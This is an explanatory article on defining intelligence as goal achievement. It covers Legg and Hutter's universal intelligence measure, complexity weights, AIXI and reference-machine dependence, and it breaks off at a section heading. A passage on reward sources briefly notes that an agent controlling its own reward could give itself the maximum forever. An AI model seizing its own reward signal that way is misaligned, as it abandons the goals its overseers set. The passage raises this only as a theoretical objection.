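# Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals: informal definitions and formal measures

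## What it means to define intelligence by success at reaching ends

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but many proposals, especially from researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), define it as roughly the ability to reach goals, or to improve matters, by effective means. Under a means-end definition like this, the intelligence of a person, an animal or a machine depends on what it can bring about, not on what goes on inside it. Several researchers have tried to quantify this ability, and two of their measures are the best known. Universal intelligence, proposed by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, adds up an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate. Optimisation power, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, measures how improbable a result at least as good would have been without the agent. Both measures require someone to decide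 beforehand what makes one outcome better than another.

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917, observed that people begin to speak of intelligence when something blocks the obvious course and a creature finds a roundabout one, not when it goes straight to what it wants. He also tested a dog, some hens and a small child by placing something desirable in plain view behind a barrier. *The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925) describes a girl of one year and three months who had been walking alone for only a few weeks. Köhler put her in a blind alley two metres long, with an attractive object beyond the partition. She pushed at the partition, looked slowly round, laughed, and trotted out and round the corner to the object. Hens given easier versions of the problem mostly rushed up and down against the wire.

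### Who defines it this way

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They identified three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success or profit with respect to some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different objectives and environments. They summarized these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

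The support for this is less even than the summary suggests. Ten of the eighteen AI researchers explicitly mention goals or ends. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, wrote of using limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote of behaviour appropriate to the ends of the system. None of the eighteen dictionary and group definitions mentions goals or ends; they mention learning, understanding, reasoning and adapting. Legg and Hutter inferred that these definitions also involve goals. They explain why in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer paper that contains their formal measure, arguing that to succeed or profit, one must have something to succeed at. The inference is reasonable, but a psychologist who wrote "adapt" may not have meant to imply a goal.

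The other much-quoted definition comes from John McCarthy, who gave the field of AI its name. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". People also reach their goals through strength, money and friends, and McCarthy used "computational" to limit the definition to the part that comes from working things out. Asked whether there was a solid definition that did not refer to human beings, he answered "not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent.

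It is hard to tell how many researchers would accept this definition today. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers, most of them academics, which criteria mattered for their own use of the word. About 86% chose generalisation, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning. Goal achievement came eighth out of ten, with 55%. This low ranking may not count against the means-end definition, because the survey explained "goal achievement" as accomplishing defined objectives and optimising for specific tasks, which is close to the narrow competence that Legg and Hutter wanted to exclude. The two most popular criteria, generalisation and adaptability, are also close to their phrase "a wide range of environments". Researchers still cite the Legg–Hutter definition. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not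 Embodiment* (2026) lists it first among five established definitions, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats it as characteristic of an influential research tradition. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), however, finds little consensus in any discipline about what intelligence is.

### The sentence, word by word

Legg and Hutter define an *agent* as anything that receives signals from its surroundings and sends signals back. They set no condition on what it is made of, so a person, a fly and a chess program all qualify. A library does not, or not in any useful way, because it does nothing with the great deal of knowledge it holds. They use the library to argue against the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon, who in 1921 counted "knowledge possessed" as part of intelligence.

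The word *ability* excludes success by luck. Köhler had to tell the two apart in his fence experiment, because a hen that dashes about at random will sometimes end up at the opening. He thought an observer could see the difference, since a real solution is one smooth run from start to finish, while an accidental one is a string of disconnected movements. Legg and Hutter give another example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Each "yes" wins the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says "yes" again, not knowing that in the thirteenth round this answer will get the player shot. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern may say "no" and live. The sensible player was still more intelligent, so intelligence must mean choosing what is most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, and a single success or failure is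 weak evidence of it.

The word *goals* excludes a mind that wants nothing, or that never uses its abilities on anything outside itself. Legg and Hutter allow that such a mind might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. They leave the choice of goals open, with good reason. Biologists might be tempted to fix one goal for every creature, such as leaving offspring, but Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on earth. But leaving the choice open means that an observer must find out what a creature is trying to do before judging how well it is doing.

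The phrase *a wide range* excludes specialists. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Köhler's dog shows how narrow a success can be. When he threw food well beyond a wire fence, she ran round the fence at once, but when he dropped it just on the other side, she stood pushing her nose at the wire. The dog and the fence were the same, so the result of a single trial would have depended on where the experimenter put the food.

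*Environments* covers everything the agent deals with, including other people and their culture. The plural also implies that the agent does not know in advance which environment it will meet, so the definition implicitly requires learning. Legg and Hutter treat whether a young child, who learns faster but knows less, is as intelligent as an adult as a question of time. Coping with a hard problem immediately depends largely on experience, and coping with it eventually may only require trying every possibility, so they settle on learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

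### Inner processes and IQ

The main alternative is to define intelligence by internal capacities. A statement that 52 experts signed in the 1990s describes it as a general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter see no conflict with their own definition. They regard such capacities as causes of intelligence, and they add that other capacities, some of which humans may lack, could also produce it. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, focuses on performance for the more practical reason that it is usually what people care about, for instance when they ask whether a machine could replace human workers.

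Detour experiments since Köhler show that success at a task may not reveal the process behind it. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) describes a set-up in which chicks saw a goal behind a barrier, then had to turn their backs on it and choose among four compartments, two of which led round to it. Experimenters later tested robots in the same set-up. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and the chicks had done about as well. The robots had no map and no stored record of where the goal was; they relied on exploration and feedback from their sensors. Kabadayi and colleagues conclude only that the task does not require a mental picture of the goal, since the chicks may still have had one. Someone who defines intelligence by process therefore cannot tell from this task whether the chicks acted intelligently.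 On a means-end definition, the chicks and robots tie on this task, and only other tasks could separate them. Whether that is a strength or a defect is among the main disputes about the definition.

IQ also differs in that it measures a person relative to a population. Alfred Binet's test of 1905, the first of the modern kind, set children 30 short tasks and compared each child with others of the same age. William Stern's original quotient divided a child's mental age by the real one and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Testers now fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale for machines, because one machine can outdo another by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology. A program's IQ relative to other programs would fall as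 they improved, even if the program itself didn't change. McCarthy also objected that the number of digits a child can repeat back correlates with other mental abilities, but even the most limited computer can do the task.

### What a definition should do, and what a test does

None of this shows that the means-end definition is the right one, and there is a case that "right" is the wrong standard. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, working on the meaning of "probability" in 1950, described a task he called explication, in which one replaces a loose everyday concept with a more exact one. Because the everyday concept is vague, no replacement can match it perfectly. As *Methodology*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Carnap, explains, there can be no "correct" replacement, only better and worse ones for a given purpose. Carnap had four requirements, all of them matters of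 degree:

- *Similarity*: the new concept should serve in most of the cases where people used the old one. Considerable differences are allowable, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives an example of failure: intelligence defined as one's time over 100 metres would be exact and simple, and would have nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.
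- *Exactness*: the rules for using it should be precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts. *Explication*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites the astronomers' definition of "planet" from 2006, which requires a body to orbit the Sun, to be nearly round and to have cleared its neighbourhood. Eight planets passed and Pluto did not.
- *Fruitfulness*: it should help people to state general laws or prove theorems.
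- *Simplicity*: it should be as simple as the other three permit.

The Legg–Hutter sentence does well on similarity and simplicity. It sorts Kasparov, Deep Blue and the library much as ordinary speakers would. It is weak on exactness, since "wide range" has no defined limits and the sentence gives no way to compare an agent that gets halfway to ten goals with one that fully reaches three. Carnap noted that sciences often move from a plain category ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number ("25 degrees"), and the formal measures are attempts to do the same for intelligence. There are also arguments against seeking exactness too early. Köhler thought that clear definitions had no place at the start of a science founded on experience. The MIRI essay gives the example of self-driving cars, on which engineers made steady progress without ever settling whether a car that follows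 a buried cable counts as one.

Carnap's requirements do not settle which definition is best. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, observes in *Working Definition*, part of A General Theory of Intelligence, that they conflict, because a more exact and simple definition is often less like the original word. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) applied a version of the same four requirements and arrived at a different definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggested giving task success a slightly larger role, to bring the definition closer to the way people speak of animals and human experts. Peter Strawson made a more fundamental objection to explication itself, arguing that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the original puzzle unsolved. Carnap replied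 that many such puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when that vagueness is removed. Strawson's objection has some force here, because someone who wonders whether a machine understands anything will not get an answer from a count of the goals it can reach.

A definition of intelligence states what the property is, while a test is a procedure for estimating it, limited by time, money and the tester's bias. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which leaves no way to call a test bad. The detour task shows why a test may need criticism. Researchers have used it in at least 127 studies on at least 96 species, variously as a measure of insight, self-restraint, memory and learning. Many of the barriers are transparent, and an animal that has never met glass may walk into one because it has not learned that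 glass is solid. Its failure then reveals little about its ability to find a way round. Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem with any test that uses food or some other reward in place of instructions, because the subject has to discover what the task is as well as how to do it, and the score mixes the two.

### Policies, rewards, utilities and bits

A small gambling game from *Universal Intelligence* is enough to explain the handful of technical terms that the formal measures use. In each round of the Two Coins Game, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 of them will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

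The player is the agent, and the coins and whoever pays out are the environment. A *policy* is a rule that gives the player's next guess for every possible history of guesses and tosses. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess 1 for the first twenty rounds, then whichever number has come up most often". The *reward* is the number the environment sends back after each guess, here $1 or $0.

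*Expected value* is the average over possible results, each weighted by its probability. With two fair coins, exactly one head turns up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. Always guessing 1 is therefore worth 50 cents a round, always guessing 2 is worth 25 cents, and guessing at random is worth about 33 cents. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so a player who keeps count and switches to guessing 2 will eventually earn twice as much per round as one who always guesses 1.

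Measuring success by total reward requires deciding when to stop counting. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. A formal measure has to specify how much distant rewards count, because that determines which agent is more successful.

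A *preference ordering* only ranks outcomes from worse to better. Most players would rank winning $2 above winning $1, and $1 above nothing. A *utility function* assigns numbers to the outcomes, so it also shows how much better one is than another. This matters when there is risk. Suppose the player may either take a certain $1 or play two rounds, guessing 1 each time, which gives a quarter chance of nothing, a half chance of $1 and a quarter chance of $2. Ann needs $2 for the bus and has little use for less, so her utilities for $0, $1 and $2 are 0, 1 and 10. Playing has an expected utility of 3 for her, against 1 for the certain dollar, so she should play. Ben mainly wants a $1 coffee, and his utilities are 0, 9 and 10. Playing has an expected utility of 7 for him, against 9 for the dollar, so he should take the dollar. Ann and Ben should choose differently even though they rank the three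 outcomes identically, so the ranking alone is not enough to determine the right choice.

*Bits* measure improbability. An event with probability *p* has an improbability of log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is the number of times a probability of 1 must be halved to reach *p*. Winning a round by guessing 1 has probability 1/2, or 1 bit, and winning by guessing 2 has probability 1/4, or 2 bits. Winning ten rounds in a row by guessing 1 has probability 1/1,024, or 10 bits, because bits add when independent probabilities multiply. Yudkowsky's optimisation power is measured in these bits.

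## Universal intelligence: Legg and Hutter's formula

*A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) gave a first short account of the measure, and their 2007 paper derives it in full. The derivation starts from the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then makes each vague part exact. Some of the choices this involves are easier to defend than others.

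### One agent in one environment

The agent and the environment take turns sending each other symbols, and the environment goes first. Each message from the environment contains an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. An environment might have just three possible messages: "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1, and "hot" with a reward of 0.3. The history is the record of everything sent so far.

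The agent, written π, is a policy that gives a probability for each next action after every possible history. The environment, written μ, does the same for each next pair of observation and reward. In the Two Coins Game, μ is the odds of winning with each guess, which stay the same from round to round. Legg and Hutter do not restrict how the agent arrives at its probabilities, so π may even be a function that no program could compute.

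The reward signals the goal to the agent. A designer could instead build in a goal, but then each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words requires an agent that understands language, and even dogs don't understand it well enough. Dog trainers avoid both problems by using treats. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get the treat, but the trainer can make the treat depend on almost any trick. Similarly, the agent's only aim in this framework is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. A full description of an environment therefore includes a goal, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments.

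### Adding up reward over time

The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. If the interaction goes on forever, the total may be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *i* steps from now by γ^*i*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away.

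Discounting makes the sum finite, but it also limits how far ahead it pays to plan. The limit is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 20 steps when γ is 0.95. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe and far too little for chess, and for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. A γ closer to 1 only moves the limit. Legg and Hutter wanted one measure of intelligence, and discounting would have given them a different measure for every γ. They considered weights that shrink as 1/*i*², under which an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, much as people of 30 seldom plan more than another 30 years. They settled on something simpler, which was to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then a plain sum with no discounting:

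V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which is at most 1.

The Two Coins Game, played forever for a dollar a round, fails this condition. It would qualify if the prize were 50 cents in the first round, 25 cents in the second, and so on. How much distant rewards should count now depends on the environment. One environment may give all its reward in the first ten steps, which favors an agent that settles early for a decent reward. Another may give nothing until the thousandth step, which favors a patient explorer.

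### Which environments count

To make "a wide range" exact, Legg and Hutter used the set of computable environments, those in which a computer program could work out the probabilities of observations and rewards. This was the largest set they could reasonably use. The set of all environments, which covers every possible way of assigning those probabilities, is too large because some of its members have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them, and most are so irregular that an agent would find nothing to learn.

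This restriction still allows random environments, because the program has to compute only the probabilities of events, not the events themselves. An environment that tosses coins is computable even though no program could predict the tosses. The set is also infinite, and there is no limit on how complicated its environments can be.

Because the set is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight in an average, and some environments have to count for more. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by looking at the problem from the agent's side. An agent that has seen some observations can usually think of many environments that would have produced them, and the observations alone cannot tell it which one it is in. The common advice is Occam's razor, which tells it to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Their example is a familiar puzzle from IQ tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?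 Nearly everyone answers 10, because the *k*-th number is 2*k*. But the formula

2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four numbers, and it gives 58 for the fifth. It is simply 2*k* plus 2(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)(*k* − 4), and the added part is zero for the first four values of *k*. Any other multiple of the added part would fit the data as well, so there is a rule for every possible fifth number. The test marks 10 as correct because 2*k* is simpler.

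The puzzle is weak support by itself, since the people who set it had a simple rule in mind, while nobody designed the world as a puzzle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, however. Only finitely many environments have descriptions shorter than any given length, so if the weights are to add up to a finite total, they must shrink towards zero as the descriptions get longer. The razor also specifies how fast the weights shrink and how the simple environments are ordered, and these are the parts open to dispute.

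### Measuring complexity

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it with a loop. The shortest program for a long string of random digits more or less has to contain the string itself.

Most strings are of the second kind. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand *n*-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits.

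Legg and Hutter apply the idea to environments by numbering them. A program can list all the computable environments in order, and the complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that prints its number on the list. These lengths depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs, but switching machines changes each length by at most a fixed amount.

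The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit of complexity halves it. This is the probability that tossing a fair coin once for each bit would produce the environment's shortest program. The reference machine accepts no program that begins with another complete program, so the weights add up to at most 1.

### Complexity and difficulty

Legg and Hutter show that a complex environment need not be difficult. They imagine a very complicated environment that gives the highest possible reward whatever the agent does. Nobody could predict what will happen next in it, yet every policy is perfect, including doing nothing. They suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex, regardless of how long the problem takes to describe.

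They nevertheless weight environments by complexity. Occam's razor is a rule about which description of the world is likely to be true, and it applies whether or not the details affect reward. To favour agents that use the razor well, the measure must base its weights on the complexity of the descriptions.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, argued for the opposite choice. He had earlier helped to devise the C-test, in which people continue sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j. The rule that generates the sequence is both the problem and the solution, so complexity and difficulty coincide. Once the agent can act, a complex environment may still have a simple good policy. A simple environment always has a fairly simple one, if running time is unlimited, because a program could contain the whole description of the environment and calculate the best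 reply. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore gives most of its weight to problems that are easy in the sense of having a simple good policy, whereas an examiner would normally give hard questions at least as much weight as easy ones. Hernández-Orallo proposed sorting tasks by the complexity of the simplest policy that does acceptably well in them, and then deciding how much each level of difficulty should count.

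The two proposals serve different purposes. Weighting environments by complexity makes sense for an agent that must guess what kind of new environment it is in. It is less useful for an examiner comparing agents, because much of the weight goes to environments that don't distinguish them. For example, a very simple environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does adds the same large amount to every score.

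### The formula, with a small example

The universal intelligence of an agent is its value in each computable environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1.

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. V represents the ability to achieve goals, the sum over all environments represents the wide range, and the goals are part of the environments. The weights add up to at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

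Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and two agents, a specialist and a learner. The specialist performs perfectly in the 10-bit environment and poorly in the others. The learner performs fairly well in the two simpler environments and poorly in the 10-bit one.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
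| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | | about 0.017 | about 0.091 |

The specialist scores 0.0125 + 0.0031 + 0.0010, and the learner scores 0.0750 + 0.0156 + 0.0001, more than five times as much. Each agent's unweighted values add up to 1.2, so the whole difference comes from giving simple environments more weight. The specialist's perfect performance in C adds only 0.0010 to its score, less than it would gain by improving from 0.10 to 0.11 in A.

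The size of each win also affects the score, though not everyone thinks it should. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares two agents only by which environments each of them wins, just as chess ratings depend on who won and not by how much. The paper's reason is that the margin of a win has no fixed meaning, because for any environment there is another exactly like it except that all the rewards are 10,000 times larger. The cap on total reward partly answers this by excluding environments with very large rewards. But it still allows copies of an environment with smaller rewards, where the same performance adds less to the score.

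### How the formula ranks some simple agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by ranking a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. The lowest-ranked agent, apart from any that try to fail, chooses its actions at random. It collects plenty of reward in environments that give reward whatever the agent does, but it does not exploit even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue also scores very low. Its value in chess is high, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. The formula gives low scores to specialists of this kind. A program that could only learn to continue 0000… and 1111… would outscore Deep Blue, because those sequences are among the simplest environments, though most people would rank Deep Blue higher.

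The first agent that learns keeps a table of the actions it has taken after each observation and the reward that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments contain some regularity that such a table can capture, so this agent ranks above both the random agent and Deep Blue.

The agent misses some simple patterns. In one environment it can go up or down, there is nothing to observe, and in round *k* it receives a reward of 2^(−*k*) if its action differs from the one before. The rewards halve each round to keep the total under the cap. The best policy is to alternate, but the agent cannot learn this because its table doesn't include its own last action. It can even do worse than chance, because it tends to repeat whichever action was rewarded first, and repeating an action earns no reward. A second learner, whose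 table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards, can find the pattern.

Both table-based learners fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a reward of 2^(−*k*−4) in round *k*, or climb, which gives none. From the top it always slides down in the next round, for a reward of 2^(−*k*). An agent that rests forever collects 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16. One that climbs in every odd round and slides in every even round collects 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, more than five times as much. The two learners consider only the next reward, which is always higher for resting than for climbing, so they stay at the bottom except when a random move sends them up. A third learner climbs because it adds its estimates of the next two rewards.

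Legg and Hutter argue that each of these learners scores higher than the one before, because it can exploit every regularity that its predecessor could and some others. The argument is plausible but is not a proof. A larger table takes longer to fill, and in an environment where the rewards halve every round, a slow learner misses the largest ones. An agent can also do better than another in almost all environments and still have a lower overall score, since a few very simple environments can outweigh all the rest. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which of two has the higher score. They leave open how high humans would score, but suggest it may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for signals from the human senses.

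### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined several years before the measure existed, has the highest score. It treats every computable environment as one it might be in, starting with the weights 2^(−K) as probabilities and revising them as observations come in. At each step it considers every possible future, averages the rewards over all the environments still possible, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

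The three environments above show how a few observations can overturn the strong initial preference for simplicity. An agent that knew it was in one of them, and used the same weights, would begin by giving A a probability of about 80%, B about 20% and C less than 1%. If it then saw something that could not happen in A, it would rule out A and revise the probability of B to 97%. If the next observation had only a 1% chance of occurring in B but was certain in C, the probability of C would rise to about 76%.

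AIXI also has no separate rule for when to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that trying something unfamiliar is worthwhile for AIXI only when what it might learn is likely to bring more reward later, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. Legg and Hutter both co-wrote that report.

AIXI comes first because of how it is defined. Adding up an agent's values across all environments with fixed weights gives the same result as putting the agent in a single mixture, made by choosing an environment at random according to those weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in such a mixture, so AIXI has the highest score as long as the same cap on rewards applies to the measure and the mixture. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking that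 Hutter had built to fit AIXI's equations. AIXI's first place is therefore not independent evidence that the measure is right. Someone who doubts that the formula captures intelligence has the same reason to doubt that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible.

The agent with the highest average score can still do worse than others in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that many agents would do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. For example, Google's self-driving system would be a safer driver than AIXI while AIXI was still working out what kind of universe it was in, though it would do worse than AIXI at anything other than driving. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a similar criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for building systems that are useful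 in this one.

Legg and Hutter also cite a proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent could do so. However, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice of starting weights can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

### Why nobody can compute the score

The formula gives every agent an exact score, but no computer program can calculate it, mainly because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. To show that this length is 500 bits for some string, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs will still be running after a year and might yet print the string, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. A search can therefore lower the upper limit on a string's complexity,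 but in general it can't prove that the limit is the true value.

AIXI is not computable either, and even if it were, the number of possible futures it has to consider would make it hopelessly impractical. Because it considers only computable environments, it also cannot consider a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how uncomputable AIXI is. They asked whether it has an "anytime algorithm", a program that someone can stop at any moment for a provisional answer and whose answers are eventually right, though nobody can tell when. They consider this the least an ideal needs if it is to guide practical research. AIXI has no such algorithm, partly because of ties. When two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but a program that only has approximate values can never be sure whether they are equal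 or differ by a trillionth. Leike and Hutter solved this problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best. They also changed how AIXI calculates value over an endless future, and the resulting version is nearly optimal and has an anytime algorithm. It is still not a practical design. Genewein and colleagues note that some programs approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step in intelligence.

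Legg and Hutter's measure cannot be computed, but they defend it by comparing it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is a sequence with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice statisticians run a long list of tests. But if they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that none of the tests detect, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the concept properly and accept that tests will fall short of the definition. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether anyone can build tests that come close enough to be useful. Legg and Veness were among those who later tried, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

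### Computable physics and the source of rewards

Legg and Hutter also answer two objections to what they assume about environments. The first is that the real universe may not be computable, in which case the sum would leave out the environment that matters most. They reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to simulate, but a computer with enough time could calculate their probabilities. Quantum computers can solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but they can't solve any that ordinary computers could never solve. If physicists did find an uncomputable process, a new theory of computation would probably follow, and the measure could be rebuilt on it. Until then, a computable approximation would still describe the world very accurately. This last point is the strongest, because it holds even if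 the universe is not computable. Genewein and colleagues call the assumption of computability "widely accepted" but "not entirely undisputed", and mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that explaining consciousness may require uncomputable physics.

The other objection concerns the cap on total reward. A game can easily limit its prizes, but it seems odd to require the same of the universe. Legg and Hutter concede more here. They say that the universe does not itself assign rewards to particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in people that interpretation happens inside, as when a hand touches something hot and it hurts. That suggests moving the reward into the agent, but an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs, and the measure would become meaningless.

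Legg and Hutter conclude that it would be more accurate to split the framework into three parts, with a goal system standing apart from both the agent and the environment and handing out rewards according to the environment's state. The cap on reward would then constrain only the goal system, not the universe. They kept the goal inside the environment because this was simpler and enough for their purposes. Others have since explored the alternative, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a general treatment of AIXI-like agents that pursue their own utility function instead of a reward from the environment.

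Because of this simplification, the formula itself determines how much each goal counts, whereas with a separate goal system someone would have to choose the goals and their weights. The sum includes every computable way of handing out reward and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A goal that takes a few bits to state, such as making a number as large as possible, counts for a great deal, while the full range of what a person cares about might take millions of bits to state and so count for almost nothing.

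## How far the score depends on the choice of weights

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an environment less weight the longer its shortest program is. This length depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess can specify the game in a few bits, far fewer than other languages need. The reference machine takes the place of the language in the formula, and Legg and Hutter left open which machine to use. The choice hardly matters for some purposes, but it can reverse a ranking of agents.

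### Why a small shift can reverse a ranking

Any universal machine can imitate any other, so changing the machine can change an environment's complexity only by a limited amount. Suppose an environment's shortest program on the old machine is 300 bits long. The new machine can run that program if it first receives a translator, a program that makes it behave like the old machine. If the translator is 50 bits long, the environment's complexity on the new machine is at most 350 bits. The same translator works for every environment, so no complexity rises by more than 50 bits, and a translator in the opposite direction limits how far any complexity can fall. Legg and Hutter therefore call Kolmogorov complexity "nearly independent" of the machine, and they expect the bound on the difference to be small for reasonable machines.

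A difference of 50 bits matters little to the complexity of a long file, but it can change a weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵, because each bit doubles or halves the weight. If all the complexities rose by 50 bits, every agent's score would fall by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. But the limit also allows some complexities to rise while others fall, which can change the ranking.

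A different machine could give the three environments complexities of 8, 5 and 2 bits instead of 3, 5 and 10, while the specialist and the learner keep the same values as before.

| Environment | New complexity | New weight | Specialist's value | Learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | | about 0.25 | about 0.04 |

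The specialist now leads by nearly six to one, where it used to trail by more than five to one, although neither agent has changed. It would also lead with smaller shifts, such as making A and B each four bits more complex and C four bits simpler than on the original machine.

If the constant for switching machines is *c* bits, the switch is certain to preserve the ranking of two agents only if one scores more than 2^(2*c*) times as high as the other, because it can lower the higher score by a factor of 2^*c* and raise the lower score by the same factor. For a constant of 50 bits, one score would have to be more than 10³⁰ times the other. Few pairs of agents could differ that much, because even random actions get some reward in the simplest environments.

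The constant matters much less in prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, on which AIXI builds, weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and revises the weights as data arrive. Switching machines changes the limit on its errors only by a constant. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that predictors that start from different machines also converge as they see more data. The guarantee is weaker for predictors that only approximate Solomonoff's method. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) analysed a predictor trained under one machine's weights and tested under another's. Their upper limit on its extra error multiplies the shortfall remaining after training by 4^*c*, which is about a million when the constant *c* is ten bits.

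A universal intelligence score lacks even this protection, because the formula adds up fixed values with fixed weights, which are never corrected using data.

### A machine built for one environment

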